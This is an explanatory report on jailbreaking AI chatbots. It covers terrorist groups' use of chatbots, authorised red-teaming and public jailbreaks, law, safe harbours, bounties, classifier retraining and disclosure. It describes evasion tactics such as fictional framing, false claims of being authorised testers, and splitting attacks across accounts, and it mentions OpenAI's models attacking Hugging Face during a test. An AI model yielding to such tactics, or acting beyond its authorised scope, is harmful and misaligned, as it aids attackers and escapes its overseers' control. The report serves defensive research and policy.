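Criminals were using jailbreaks by 2023. That year, Shen and colleagues cited research that had found jailbreaks in underground services built on public language models. More recently, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in offensive hacking, but this evidence is harder to assess because they give no details of the model, the targets or what the jailbreaks added to the criminals' existing tools.

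A study of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, provides much more detail. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published it on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the group's two factions, one of which is affiliated with Islamic State. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, maintain weapons and build more powerful explosives.

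Former members said that Islamic State had sent people to train their commanders, including in how to get past safeguards. The trainers brought laptops with software to hide the users' location and encrypt their data, as Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, reports. Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*, a Greek account of the findings, adds that members had paid subscriptions to several chatbots, and that one former commander described a dedicated AI unit of 23 people. Some experienced members disguised dangerous requests as harmless ones, for instance by claiming to be working on a film, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Boko Haram now prompts AI?*

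These accounts are good evidence that the group seriously tried to jailbreak chatbots, but weaker evidence of how much the jailbreaks helped. Many of the reported uses may not have needed one. In the best-known example, fighters asked how to jump motorcycles over the trenches around military bases, a question that a chatbot might well answer for a stunt rider. Eighteen of them died in training and eight made the jump, so the advice was not very accurate. Former members also said AI had helped make their bombs stronger, but we can't tell from interviews how much of the improvement came from a chatbot and how much from the group's own bomb-makers.

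The headlines also make the testimony seem more recent than it is. Juelich conducted the interviews in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), but ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024. Their experience is therefore weak evidence about the safeguards on the strongest models of 2026.

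Some separate evidence suggests that the practice continues more widely. Dnews, relaying an Al Jazeera report, reports that researchers from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremists online, infiltrated a forum of Islamic State supporters and saw members giving each other instructions for getting around AI restrictions. Their observation does not confirm that the instructions work. Experts cited by Pulse Nigeria expect AI to make extremist groups more capable but not to transform terrorism in the near future.

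In a statement in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich urges governments and companies to test their systems against trained groups that "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". Many tests measure what one person can do in one conversation, but a group can divide a request among several accounts and several companies' chatbots, so that no developer sees enough of it to recognise the danger.

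## What separates an authorised test from a public jailbreak?

Unlike a public jailbreaker, an authorised tester has an agreement with the developer that sets a scope and a duty to report. Both can get the same forbidden answer from the same model with the same prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't show who had permission. Authorised tests and public jailbreaks usually differ in other ways too, but those differences have exceptions.

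### The two practices compared

| | Authorised test | Public jailbreak | Essential or usual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The developer agrees beforehand | None, and the terms of use usually forbid it | Essential |
| Purpose | To find failures and repair them | Anything from a joke to research to a crime | Usual |
| Coverage | A planned search within an agreed scope | Whatever occurs to the person | The scope is essential, the plan only usual |
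| Access | Often early versions, weaker safeguards or classifier scores | The public product or downloaded weights | Usual |
| Records | Prompt, answer, model version and severity | Often just a screenshot | Usual |
| Dangerous output | The tester stores it securely and shares it with few people | The finder decides | Usual |
| Who learns of the result | The developer first, and perhaps nobody else | Anyone the finder tells, perhaps not the developer | The duty to tell the developer is essential, secrecy only usual |
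| Who answers for harm | The developer accepts the risk of work within the scope | The finder risks a ban, a lawsuit or prosecution | Usual |

An authorised test doesn't necessarily differ from a public jailbreak in its purpose or the quality of its records. A hired tester may care only about the fee, and an uninvited one may want to protect the public. An academic who attacks a released model without permission may log every attempt for publication, while a contractor in a hurry may save only the successful ones.

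Coverage has the greatest effect on what a result can show. A public jailbreak shows only that a weakness exists, while a red team that works through a list can also report where it failed, which gives the developer some evidence of how well the model resists attack.

Some cases fit neither description, and some fit both. Someone who steals an unreleased model and breaks its safeguards has carried out neither an authorised test nor a public jailbreak. If a bank hires a consultant to attack its network and she jailbreaks a chatbot to help her do it, she has the bank's permission for the network attack but not the developer's permission for the jailbreak.

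### One prompt, found twice

Suppose a developer hires Maria to test whether its next chatbot will help with chemical weapons, and she finds a role-play prompt that produces a detailed answer to one of eight test questions. She saves the prompt, the answer and the model's version number. She then tries the prompt ten more times on the same question, and it works six times. It works on only one of the other seven questions, so she reports a narrow jailbreak.

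Maria sends her report through the agreed channel and keeps the chemical details out of ordinary email. A chemist working for the developer checks whether the answer is accurate. The developer retrains the model, and Maria attacks it again with variations on her prompt. The release may slip by a week. If the developer decides the flaw is tolerable and releases the model anyway, the public may never hear about the flaw, because Maria's contract may forbid her to publish.

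Now suppose Maria never found the prompt, and a user called Daniel discovers it three months after release. He posts it with a screenshot of the answer. By evening hundreds of people have copied it, and some use it for requests Daniel would never have made. The developer may see the post within an hour or miss it for weeks. The developer then has to work out which version of the model Daniel used and how many attempts he needed.

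The developer can block Daniel's wording and suspend his account, but other people still have the prompt. They may be able to make it work again with small changes, just as researchers revived the blocked prompts of 2023 by adding typing errors. One advantage of Daniel's post over Maria's report is that the developer can't quietly decide to leave the flaw alone.

Most of the difference in danger comes from who learns of the prompt first, and when. If Daniel had reported the prompt privately and waited for a fix, the outcome would have been much closer to Maria's. But he would have had no promise of protection, and perhaps nobody to report it to.

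### The terms of use

Developers give or withhold permission mainly through contracts with their users. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that a usage policy lists what customers may and may not do with a model, and that the terms of service make a breach grounds for closing the customer's account or taking legal action. The paper compares the policies of seven companies and finds that the terms for the most popular systems prohibited jailbreaking, whatever the reason.

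OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, but the researchers knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". It gave him no warning or explanation and did not refund the hundreds of dollars he had paid in fees.

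This evidence comes mainly from the researchers' own experience and conversations with colleagues, and the artist, Reid Southen, is one of the paper's authors. The researchers acknowledge that their sample omits anyone the rules deterred from doing research at all, so the effect could be larger than they describe. A suspension can also disrupt all of a researcher's other work on the model, which may depend on the same account. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that probing for harmful outputs still broke developers' usage policies.

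### Is a jailbreak a computer crime?

Breaking a company's terms isn't in itself a crime. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, allows prosecutions and private lawsuits over access to a computer without authorisation, or beyond what the user's authorisation permits. A jailbreaker, however, usually has a valid account and enters prompts through the interface the developer provides.

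In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. That makes it harder to treat an ordinary jailbreak as hacking, but the court left open whether breaking a limit set only by contract could count as exceeding authorised access. A jailbreaker who used a prompt to extract another customer's files would face much greater legal risk than one who got the model to write a rude poem.

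The risk of a lawsuit is more than theoretical. Longpre and colleagues note that when the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into the model was hacking.

In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Act, according to CyberScoop. The department defines such research as testing done solely to investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the findings used mainly to improve security or safety. A tester's purpose therefore matters to prosecutors, even though it doesn't determine whether something is a public jailbreak. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who studies racist or false answers, which are not security flaws in the usual sense.

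Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer intending to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent to "access of the kind in question". A prosecutor could argue that a provider whose terms forbid jailbreaks has not consented to that kind of access. The defendant could reply that he only received answers from a service he was entitled to use. Both arguments are plausible, and the Act as passed contains no specific defence for good-faith research. In 2026 NCC Group, a British security company, told Parliament that important questions remained about modernising the country's cybercrime laws.

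### The Copyright Office's decision

American researchers also worried about copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. If a safety filter counted as such a measure, someone who jailbroke a model might break the law even without copying anything. The Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years, and in the round that ended in October 2024 it considered one for AI research.

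Jonathan Weiss requested an exemption for research into bias. Supporters, including a group of academics and the bug-bounty company HackerOne, asked the office to extend it to other harmful outputs. They listed barriers that researchers face, such as compulsory accounts, limits on the number of requests, and filters that adversarial text can defeat. Opponents replied that these barriers were mostly contract terms rather than access controls. The licensing bodies for DVD and Blu-ray protection added that an exemption for anything containing AI could extend to disc players and televisions.

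The U.S. Copyright Office refused the exemption, but its reasons were fairly encouraging for researchers. Its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) accepts that the research is socially important and likely to be non-infringing, and finds that the conduct in question is unlikely to fall under section 1201. It attributes the researchers' difficulties to the companies' control of their own platforms. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing someone's account. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) stressed that the refusal was not a judgement on the policy behind the research.

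The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, reads the decision as confirming that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. That reading is reasonable but slightly optimistic, because the office was deciding whether the supporters had proved a need for an exemption. It worked from what it called a limited record and considered only generative AI that companies run as an online service. A court could disagree in a particular case. The decision made clear that researchers who want to keep their accounts need a promise from the developer or a new law from Congress.

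### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith within stated rules. Some AI companies offered one in early 2024, but Longpre and colleagues found that these promises mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as access to someone else's account. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the sole right to decide whether researchers had acted in good faith, so researchers could find out only after testing whether the promise covered them.

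Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and keeping the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an independent appeal if it did. Universities or non-profits could also approve researchers in advance, so companies could not reserve access for people they liked. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, June 2024) made the case for these protections to policymakers, arguing that the threat of bans discouraged safety research.

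One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people did, which they would have to justify afterwards, and not on what they called themselves. Someone who sold a jailbreak or published it early would lose the protection. This answer works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but is less convincing for account suspensions, because a company that sees someone extracting weapons information has to decide immediately whether to stop them. If it waits and is wrong, a later finding of bad faith won't get the information back. Approval in advance handles this better than appeals do, although it excludes people who have no institution to vouch for them.

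In response to a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt for their testing programmes. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, to waive conflicting terms of service to a limited extent, and to support the researcher if someone else sues. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, an adopting company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it may not withdraw the protection retroactively. Both rules address weaknesses that Longpre and colleagues had identified two years earlier.

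HackerOne turns on its safe harbour for traditional security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the newer AI version. The launch announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but doesn't name any company that had adopted the AI safe harbour. Adopting it doesn't change the scope of a company's programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that safe harbours may not clearly protect people who report jailbreaks, because developers often exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security channels.

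A company can also give permission only for systems it owns or controls. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had authorised the test, but it had no power to authorise an attack on another company's computers.

### Material that is illegal even in a test

No company can give permission to break the criminal law. Longpre and colleagues point out that asking a model for certain images can be illegal even when the person asking is red-teaming. The clearest example is sexual imagery of children, which is illegal to make or possess in Britain even if a computer generated it. A tester could therefore commit an offence by proving that a safeguard had failed.

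The developer can test its prompt filter with the image generator switched off, but this doesn't show what the generator would produce if a request got through. One reason the UK government gave for changing the law was that developers could not identify when their safeguards failed. In November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that developers and public safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" from testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The minister was introducing amendments to create a defence for authorised testers that would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

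The amended bill became law on 29 April 2026, but the Act does not itself authorise anyone to test. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes the "Technology Testing Defence" as a delegated power, so a minister must use it to permit particular organisations to test. The Act also makes it an offence to possess or supply an AI model adapted to produce this imagery, with a maximum sentence of five years. The minister can allow testers to possess such a model for a suitable purpose, such as finding out what it can do.

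*Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWF, notes that only some of the Act's provisions came into force on 29 June. In July the official text of *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026), which contains the new offence for England and Wales, was still labelled "Prospective", meaning it was not yet in force. That label doesn't show when the separate testing defence will take effect, but a tester can't rely on the defence until regulations are in force and authorise that tester. The older laws against making and possessing the images apply in the meantime.

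The developer's permission is enough to make a test legitimate for most harms, but tests involving these images also need the state's permission. An independent researcher with good motives and a generous safe harbour is no better protected than anyone else.

### Contests and uninvited researchers

An authorised test can still be open to almost anyone. For the DEF CON contest in August 2023, developers agreed to let visitors attack their models. Each visitor had 50 minutes on one of the organisers' laptops and chose from 21 challenges, such as making a model reveal a hidden credit card number or state a political falsehood. Successful attacks earned points. The models were anonymous, so visitors could not single out a company they disliked.

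Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run the contest, later counted about 2,200 participants and more than 17,000 conversations. If each person had one full session, they spent about 1,800 hours on the models, slightly more than testers spent attacking Anthropic's final classifier system. But across eight models and 21 challenges, that is only about 11 hours per challenge on each model. The contest was good at collecting many kinds of failures from a wide range of people, but poorly suited to finding attacks that take days to develop.

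The contest met all three conditions for an authorised test. The developers had given permission, the challenges set the scope, and the organisers' software recorded the conversations, which took the place of a duty to report. Visitors needed no contract or qualifications. If one of them had gone home and used a winning prompt on the same company's public chatbot, that would have been a public jailbreak.

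A test is authorised if the developer has agreed to it, whether or not the researchers are paid. If a university team attacks a released chatbot without that agreement, the result is a public jailbreak, even if the team does nearly everything else a hired red team does, such as keeping careful records and telling the developer before publishing.

Some developers have made it easier for outsiders to test with permission. Anthropic, for example, lets anyone submit cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 under published rules, so a researcher who follows them has at least some of the permission that an uninvited researcher lacks. Whether the rules protect the testing itself, and not only the report, depends on what Anthropic promises about account suspensions and lawsuits.

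Researchers can avoid the risk of a ban by using models they can download and run on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues cite this as one reason so much research concentrated on Meta's Llama models. The developer may still revoke the licence, though, and researchers who choose models for convenience may neglect the systems that most people use.

### A claim of permission typed into a prompt

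In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, for espionage. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The operators told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and were running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

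This is Anthropic's own account, and some outside security specialists complained that it contained too little technical detail for them to check. But the trick it describes needs no special skill. A model reading a prompt cannot call the supposed employer or inspect a contract, and a spy can type the same sentence as an honest tester just as easily.

A user's claim to be an authorised tester may be a slight reason for suspicion. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help breaking into a computer system, and ten of them are criminals. If all ten claim to be authorised testers, but only 30% of the 990 honest people mention their authorisation, then 307 people make the claim. Criminals are 1% of everyone who asked but about 3.3% of those who claimed authorisation. A model that relaxed its safeguards only for people who made the claim would relax them for every criminal and refuse most of the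 honest people.

Yet the distinction the spies exploited is real. In its description of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic says that penetration testing, in which specialists break into a system with its owner's consent, involves many of the same actions as a crime. It concludes that the difference is who does the work and with what authorisation. Since its classifiers can't verify this from the text, Anthropic expects to block such requests from everyone, including honest security professionals, until it can limit access to "known good actors".

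Proof of permission has to come from outside the conversation. A developer can check a tester's identity, sign a contract and attach special access to that person's account. Longpre and colleagues suggest giving universities and other trusted bodies their own access keys and holding each one responsible for any misuse of its keys. The developer would still need to monitor these accounts, because people can steal or lend a key. To be sure that the target's owner agreed to the attack, the developer would also need evidence from that owner, because a genuine security firm can pass an identity check and still attack a system nobody hired it to test.

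## How do public jailbreaks improve the tests, and how do test findings reach the public?

A developer that sees a public jailbreak can block its exact wording within hours, but slightly altered copies will soon get past the block. For lasting protection, the developer has to work out why the prompt worked, train the safeguards against that technique, and keep testing for it. The developer can't start any of this until it hears about the jailbreak, and other developers with the same weakness may never hear about it.

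### From a post to a permanent test

The imaginary Daniel posted his role-play prompt with a screenshot. The developer might find the prompt by watching jailbreaking forums, searching its own logs or receiving a report. Staff then have to reproduce the answer, which takes more than the prompt. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Claude comes in many versions and modes, and that people reach it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. To repair a flaw, the developer needs to know which of these the finder used. Most reporting forms have no dedicated field for anything beyond the model's name.

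Once a public jailbreak works in the developer's own tests, staff compare it with attacks they already know. If it uses a known technique, they may need only a few more examples of it. If the technique is new, a language model can write hundreds of variants that keep the technique and change the request. Staff add the new examples to the training data for the model or its classifier, along with harmless prompts in the same style, so the safeguards don't learn to refuse every prompt in that style.

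The developer then adds the prompt and some of its variants to the attacks it runs against every later model, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It has to keep some variants out of the training data so that they remain a fair test. Even then, the collection becomes less informative as developers adjust their defences to it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can produce defences fitted to a limited set of cases, and recommend regular attacks by people as well.

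Retraining a classifier won't fix every jailbreak. While developing their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could create effective jailbreaks. If a configuration error keeps a prompt from reaching the classifier, developers have to fix the error itself.

### Mining ordinary users' conversations

Developers can search chatbot conversations for jailbreaks instead of waiting for people to post them. Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, searched two public collections of conversations in which nobody had asked the users to attempt jailbreaks. They started with conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, then kept the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model with only light safety training, about 16,850 in all.

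The researchers read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then identified known tactics in the whole set and described new ones. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, which software grouped into 5,688 clusters by the similarity of their descriptions. The average prompt combined about six tactics. Less familiar ones included opening with a content warning and framing the harmful request as a joke. The number of clusters depends on how similar two descriptions must be to be grouped together, so there aren't necessarily 5,688 distinct ways to break a model. NVIDIA's interview study identified 35 techniques.

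The researchers had a language model rewrite harmful requests using random selections of the tactics, and two filters removed rewrites that had drifted off the subject or were no longer harmful. They compared this method with PAIR, an earlier one in which a language model keeps revising its attack based on the target's answers. Against GPT-4, both methods found at least one working attack for about four in five requests, but the mined tactics were better at finding several. For goals of finding one to five different attacks within 30 tries, the mined tactics succeeded 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 44.9% for PAIR. Finding several attacks helps developers fix a model because they can train it only against attacks they know about.

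Jiang and colleagues also built a training set of about 262,000 prompts with suitable answers. It contained plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of them, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. They trained copies of a small Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples and added different parts of this set:

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests answered | "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks that worked | Jailbreaks from mined tactics that worked | Harmless imitation jailbreaks refused |
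|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak-style requests, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only, in both styles | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The model trained only on harmful examples refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Adding harmless examples to the training data eliminated nearly all of these mistaken refusals. Training on plain requests alone did little to prevent jailbreaks, which supports Wei and colleagues' explanation that models fail on forms of request their safety training did not cover.

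The 1.7% in the last row understates how often jailbreaks work, because the same method produced both the test prompts and the training prompts. The "Do Anything Now" prompts are a fairer test, since they came from Shen and colleagues' separate collection, and 14% of them still worked. The mining also missed any jailbreak where the moderation tool flagged neither the prompt nor the answer.

### Blocking a class of attack from one example

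Assembling tens of thousands of training examples takes time, and a developer may have only one example of a new public jailbreak. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection a developer could build from so few examples. They argued that developers should prepare to fix defences quickly instead of relying on perfect resistance, because people had broken even leading defences within hours of their release.

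The researchers tested three models, each protected by a safety classifier that screened prompts, against six kinds of attack, including encoded requests and gradual steering over several turns. For each kind, the defenders saw one or a few successful attacks. A language model then summarised the technique and wrote 1,000 similar attacks for other harmful requests. The researchers tried five ways of using this material, from listing suspicious text patterns to retraining the classifier.

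Retraining with one example of each kind of attack worked best. It cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. To imitate attackers who adjust their methods, the researchers also tested altered attacks that the defenders had not seen, such as ones using a different encoding. Retraining cut the success rate of these by a factor of more than 15. If half of all attacks had worked before the repair, about 0.2% of the familiar ones and 3% of the altered ones would work afterwards. The text patterns also stopped most familiar attacks but were much less effective against altered ones.

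Most of the benefit came from the imitations. When the classifier trained on only the original examples, about 12% of all attacks, familiar and altered, still succeeded. With 1,000 imitations of each example, about 1.3% did.

The best defence hardly increased refusals of harmless prompts, but this part of the test was easy. The harmless training and test prompts came from the same public collection, and filters had already removed inappropriate material from it. The retrained classifier might block harmless prompts from chemists or security specialists more often than it blocked those in the test. The altered attacks were also fixed in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the repair works might design new attacks to get around it.

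A repair of this kind comes only after a jailbreak has succeeded at least once. The method assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the model has given it, and that the damage done by then is tolerable. Peng and colleagues think it suits misuse that requires long use of a jailbroken model, because the developer has time to notice. Attackers may also reveal a jailbreak by trying it on something minor first, such as a swear word. When a single answer could cause great harm, a fast repair can't replace safeguards that work from the start.

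Later studies support continual retraining but show its limits. *JailbreaksOverTime* found that a fixed classifier eventually stops working as attacks change. The study combined regular retraining with a monitor for prompts that consistently produce harmful answers when joined to a harmful request. The monitor can catch radically new jailbreaks, but it was less accurate than the retrained classifier on familiar ones.

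The choice of training attacks also affects how well the protection carries over. In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025), training on a pair of attacks that hide requests inside invented scenarios or computer code protected well against unfamiliar attacks. Training on another pair, one of which reverses the text, helped less. A developer that trains a model against each public jailbreak as it appears may therefore get much broader protection from some jailbreaks than from others.

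*DARWIN* (2026) describes a classifier that trains continuously against an attacking program, which keeps developing new techniques. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe material across nine benchmarks, more than any other classifier in the comparison. That figure doesn't measure how many harmless requests it blocked.

### Bounties and contests

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules, so it gives someone like Daniel a reason to become an authorised tester instead of posting his prompt. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Accepted applicants receive the test questions and free access to a copy of the live system. Anthropic also wants the programme to be a central channel for reporting jailbreaks already circulating in public.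 Some bounties start before release. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited outsiders to attack classifiers the company had not yet deployed publicly.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* was stricter, requiring selected applicants to find one prompt that, in a new conversation, drew answers to all five biology questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI later raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6, which has been the only model in scope since 27 July 2026.

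The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers flaws such as prompt injections that work at least half the time, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI gives the example of jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Excluding these is reasonable, because a company that paid for them would soon receive more reports than it could read. But the exclusion also covers serious jailbreaks, which are left to the private programmes.

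Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a bounty programme called 0DIN that covers commonly used models from any developer. Under 0DIN's terms, someone who finds a flaw can first submit a summary and hear within three business days whether it qualifies and roughly what it might earn. 0DIN tries to check the full report within two weeks. After agreeing a contract with the finder, it sends the developer an overview, and the developer can ask for the details. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards and $15,000 for extracting its weights. The terms allow up to $5,000 for a high-severity jailbreak.

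Gray Swan, an AI security company, collects attacks through its Arena, a site for public jailbreaking contests. The contests inform the company's Frontier Hazard Tracker. Gray Swan says the Arena has had more than 23,000 participants, though that number doesn't show how hard they tried.

Bounties and contests reward success, so they give participants little reason to record what failed. Someone who spends 100 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and doesn't find one may earn nothing, and the developer may never learn which approaches its safeguards withstood. A developer that wants evidence of how thoroughly its safeguards were tested still has to pay testers for their time.

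### Publishing what testers find

Findings from authorised tests reach the public through system cards, research papers, test sets and software, some of it free for anyone to use. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that Microsoft and NVIDIA were contributing tools to a shared collection of security tools. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for identifying risks in AI systems, and NVIDIA's Garak scans language models for weaknesses. Peng and colleagues published all of their attacks and defences. 0DIN publishes classifications of jailbreaks and supplies defenders with a scanner and a feed of current threats.

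The case for publication is strongest when many developers share a weakness. Jiang and colleagues complained in 2024 that leading companies kept their safety training data secret, even when they published their models' weights. In their tests, models trained on open data were easier to jailbreak than models trained on the companies' private data. Publication lets smaller developers catch up, lets other researchers check claims about a model's safety, and gives slow developers a reason to act.

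The same material can help attackers. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly with published ideas, and a criminal could do the same. Developers can also train their models on a published test set, which raises their scores without necessarily making the models harder to break. Jiang and colleagues reported that many safety benchmarks were already contaminated in this way or were so easy that they couldn't separate good models from bad ones.

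FAR.AI's results support publication more than they count against it. Defences already existed for every weakness it found, but two of the developers had not used them well. The techniques were widely known, so keeping them secret would have protected very little.

Anyone can immediately copy a new, working prompt for weapons information, while other researchers can learn most of what they need from a description of the technique and its success rate. Jiang and colleagues paired each harmful prompt in their training data with a refusal. This is a reasonable compromise, because the data can be used to train a model to decline without supplying the dangerous answer. For weapons, it makes sense to publish the class of attack and the defence first, and to withhold working prompts until affected developers have repaired their systems. Because developers can't recall downloadable models, this may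 mean withholding prompts that work on those models indefinitely.

### What is wrong with the reporting system?

In their August 2026 article, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, that the bounties that do accept them require researchers to stay silent, and that developers grade the severity of flaws in their own models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he knows the system well but also has a professional interest in reforming it. The published terms support most of the article's claims.

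They identify OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with a definite way for people to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for ordinary security flaws. 0DIN partly fills this gap by accepting reports about any widely used model. But it contacts developers through their public security addresses, and a team whose rules exclude jailbreaks may not act on the report.

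Google considers a reward programme for security flaws the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company still encourages researchers to report jailbreaks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that Google says it "cares deeply" about these problems and directs researchers to the reporting tools inside its products.

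Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support this claim about blocking prompts. Google is right that blocking prompts doesn't remove the underlying weakness, since old GPT-3.5 jailbreaks worked again when they contained typing errors. But a problem that takes years to solve completely still needs a reporting channel, because a partial fix can protect people in the meantime.

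Google's in-product tools are a poor substitute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as unlawful. Neither option had a place to describe the jailbreak, and the legal form included a warning that Google might take no action.

The complaint about silence is also largely correct. Anthropic's biology programme forbids participants from revealing any jailbreak without its consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Confidentiality makes sense until a flaw is repaired, because a leaked prompt could help someone build a weapon. Protecting the test questions is also sensible, since they show which information the developer considers most dangerous. But these reasons don't justify a permanent ban on describing a repaired flaw in general terms. The agreements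 may also stop a researcher from warning a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic launched a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on the bounty platform HackerOne after the US government suspended access to the model. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. Finders can tell other affected developers, and can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, but they receive no payment.

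| Programme | Who can submit | Reward for a jailbreak | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Nothing about the jailbreak without Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000, or less for a partial success | The confidentiality agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5) | Anyone | None | The findings, once Anthropic has agreed the timing |
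| 0DIN | Adults with no business ties to the developer or Mozilla | Usually $500 to $1,000 | The findings, after 0DIN's own disclosure |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure rather than the severity of the harm. That is plausible but hard to establish from one company. Anthropic may also be more cautious about biology because some of the harm there would be irreversible.

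Self-grading creates a conflict of interest, because a company that advertises its resistance to jailbreaks has a reason to call a successful one minor. Anthropic's terms leave the grading to its "sole criteria and discretion", based on an internal scoring guide. A very detailed public guide might help attackers recognise useful answers, but a general one would not. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for a guide detailed enough for an independent specialist to apply, and for a right of appeal. Anthropic has since worked with other companies on a common severity scale for cyber jailbreaks.

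They also suggest that developers may ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, because a written record of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who raised this concern in 2024, but no case in which a developer ignored a report for that reason. Reports could also go unanswered because nobody checks the inbox.

### Coordinated disclosure and FLARE-AI

Security researchers faced similar disputes over ordinary software and settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University, has managed such cases since 1988. After receiving a report, it brings together the affected companies and keeps the flaw secret for a set period while they work on a fix. It then publishes an advisory, so no single company can suppress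 the finding indefinitely.

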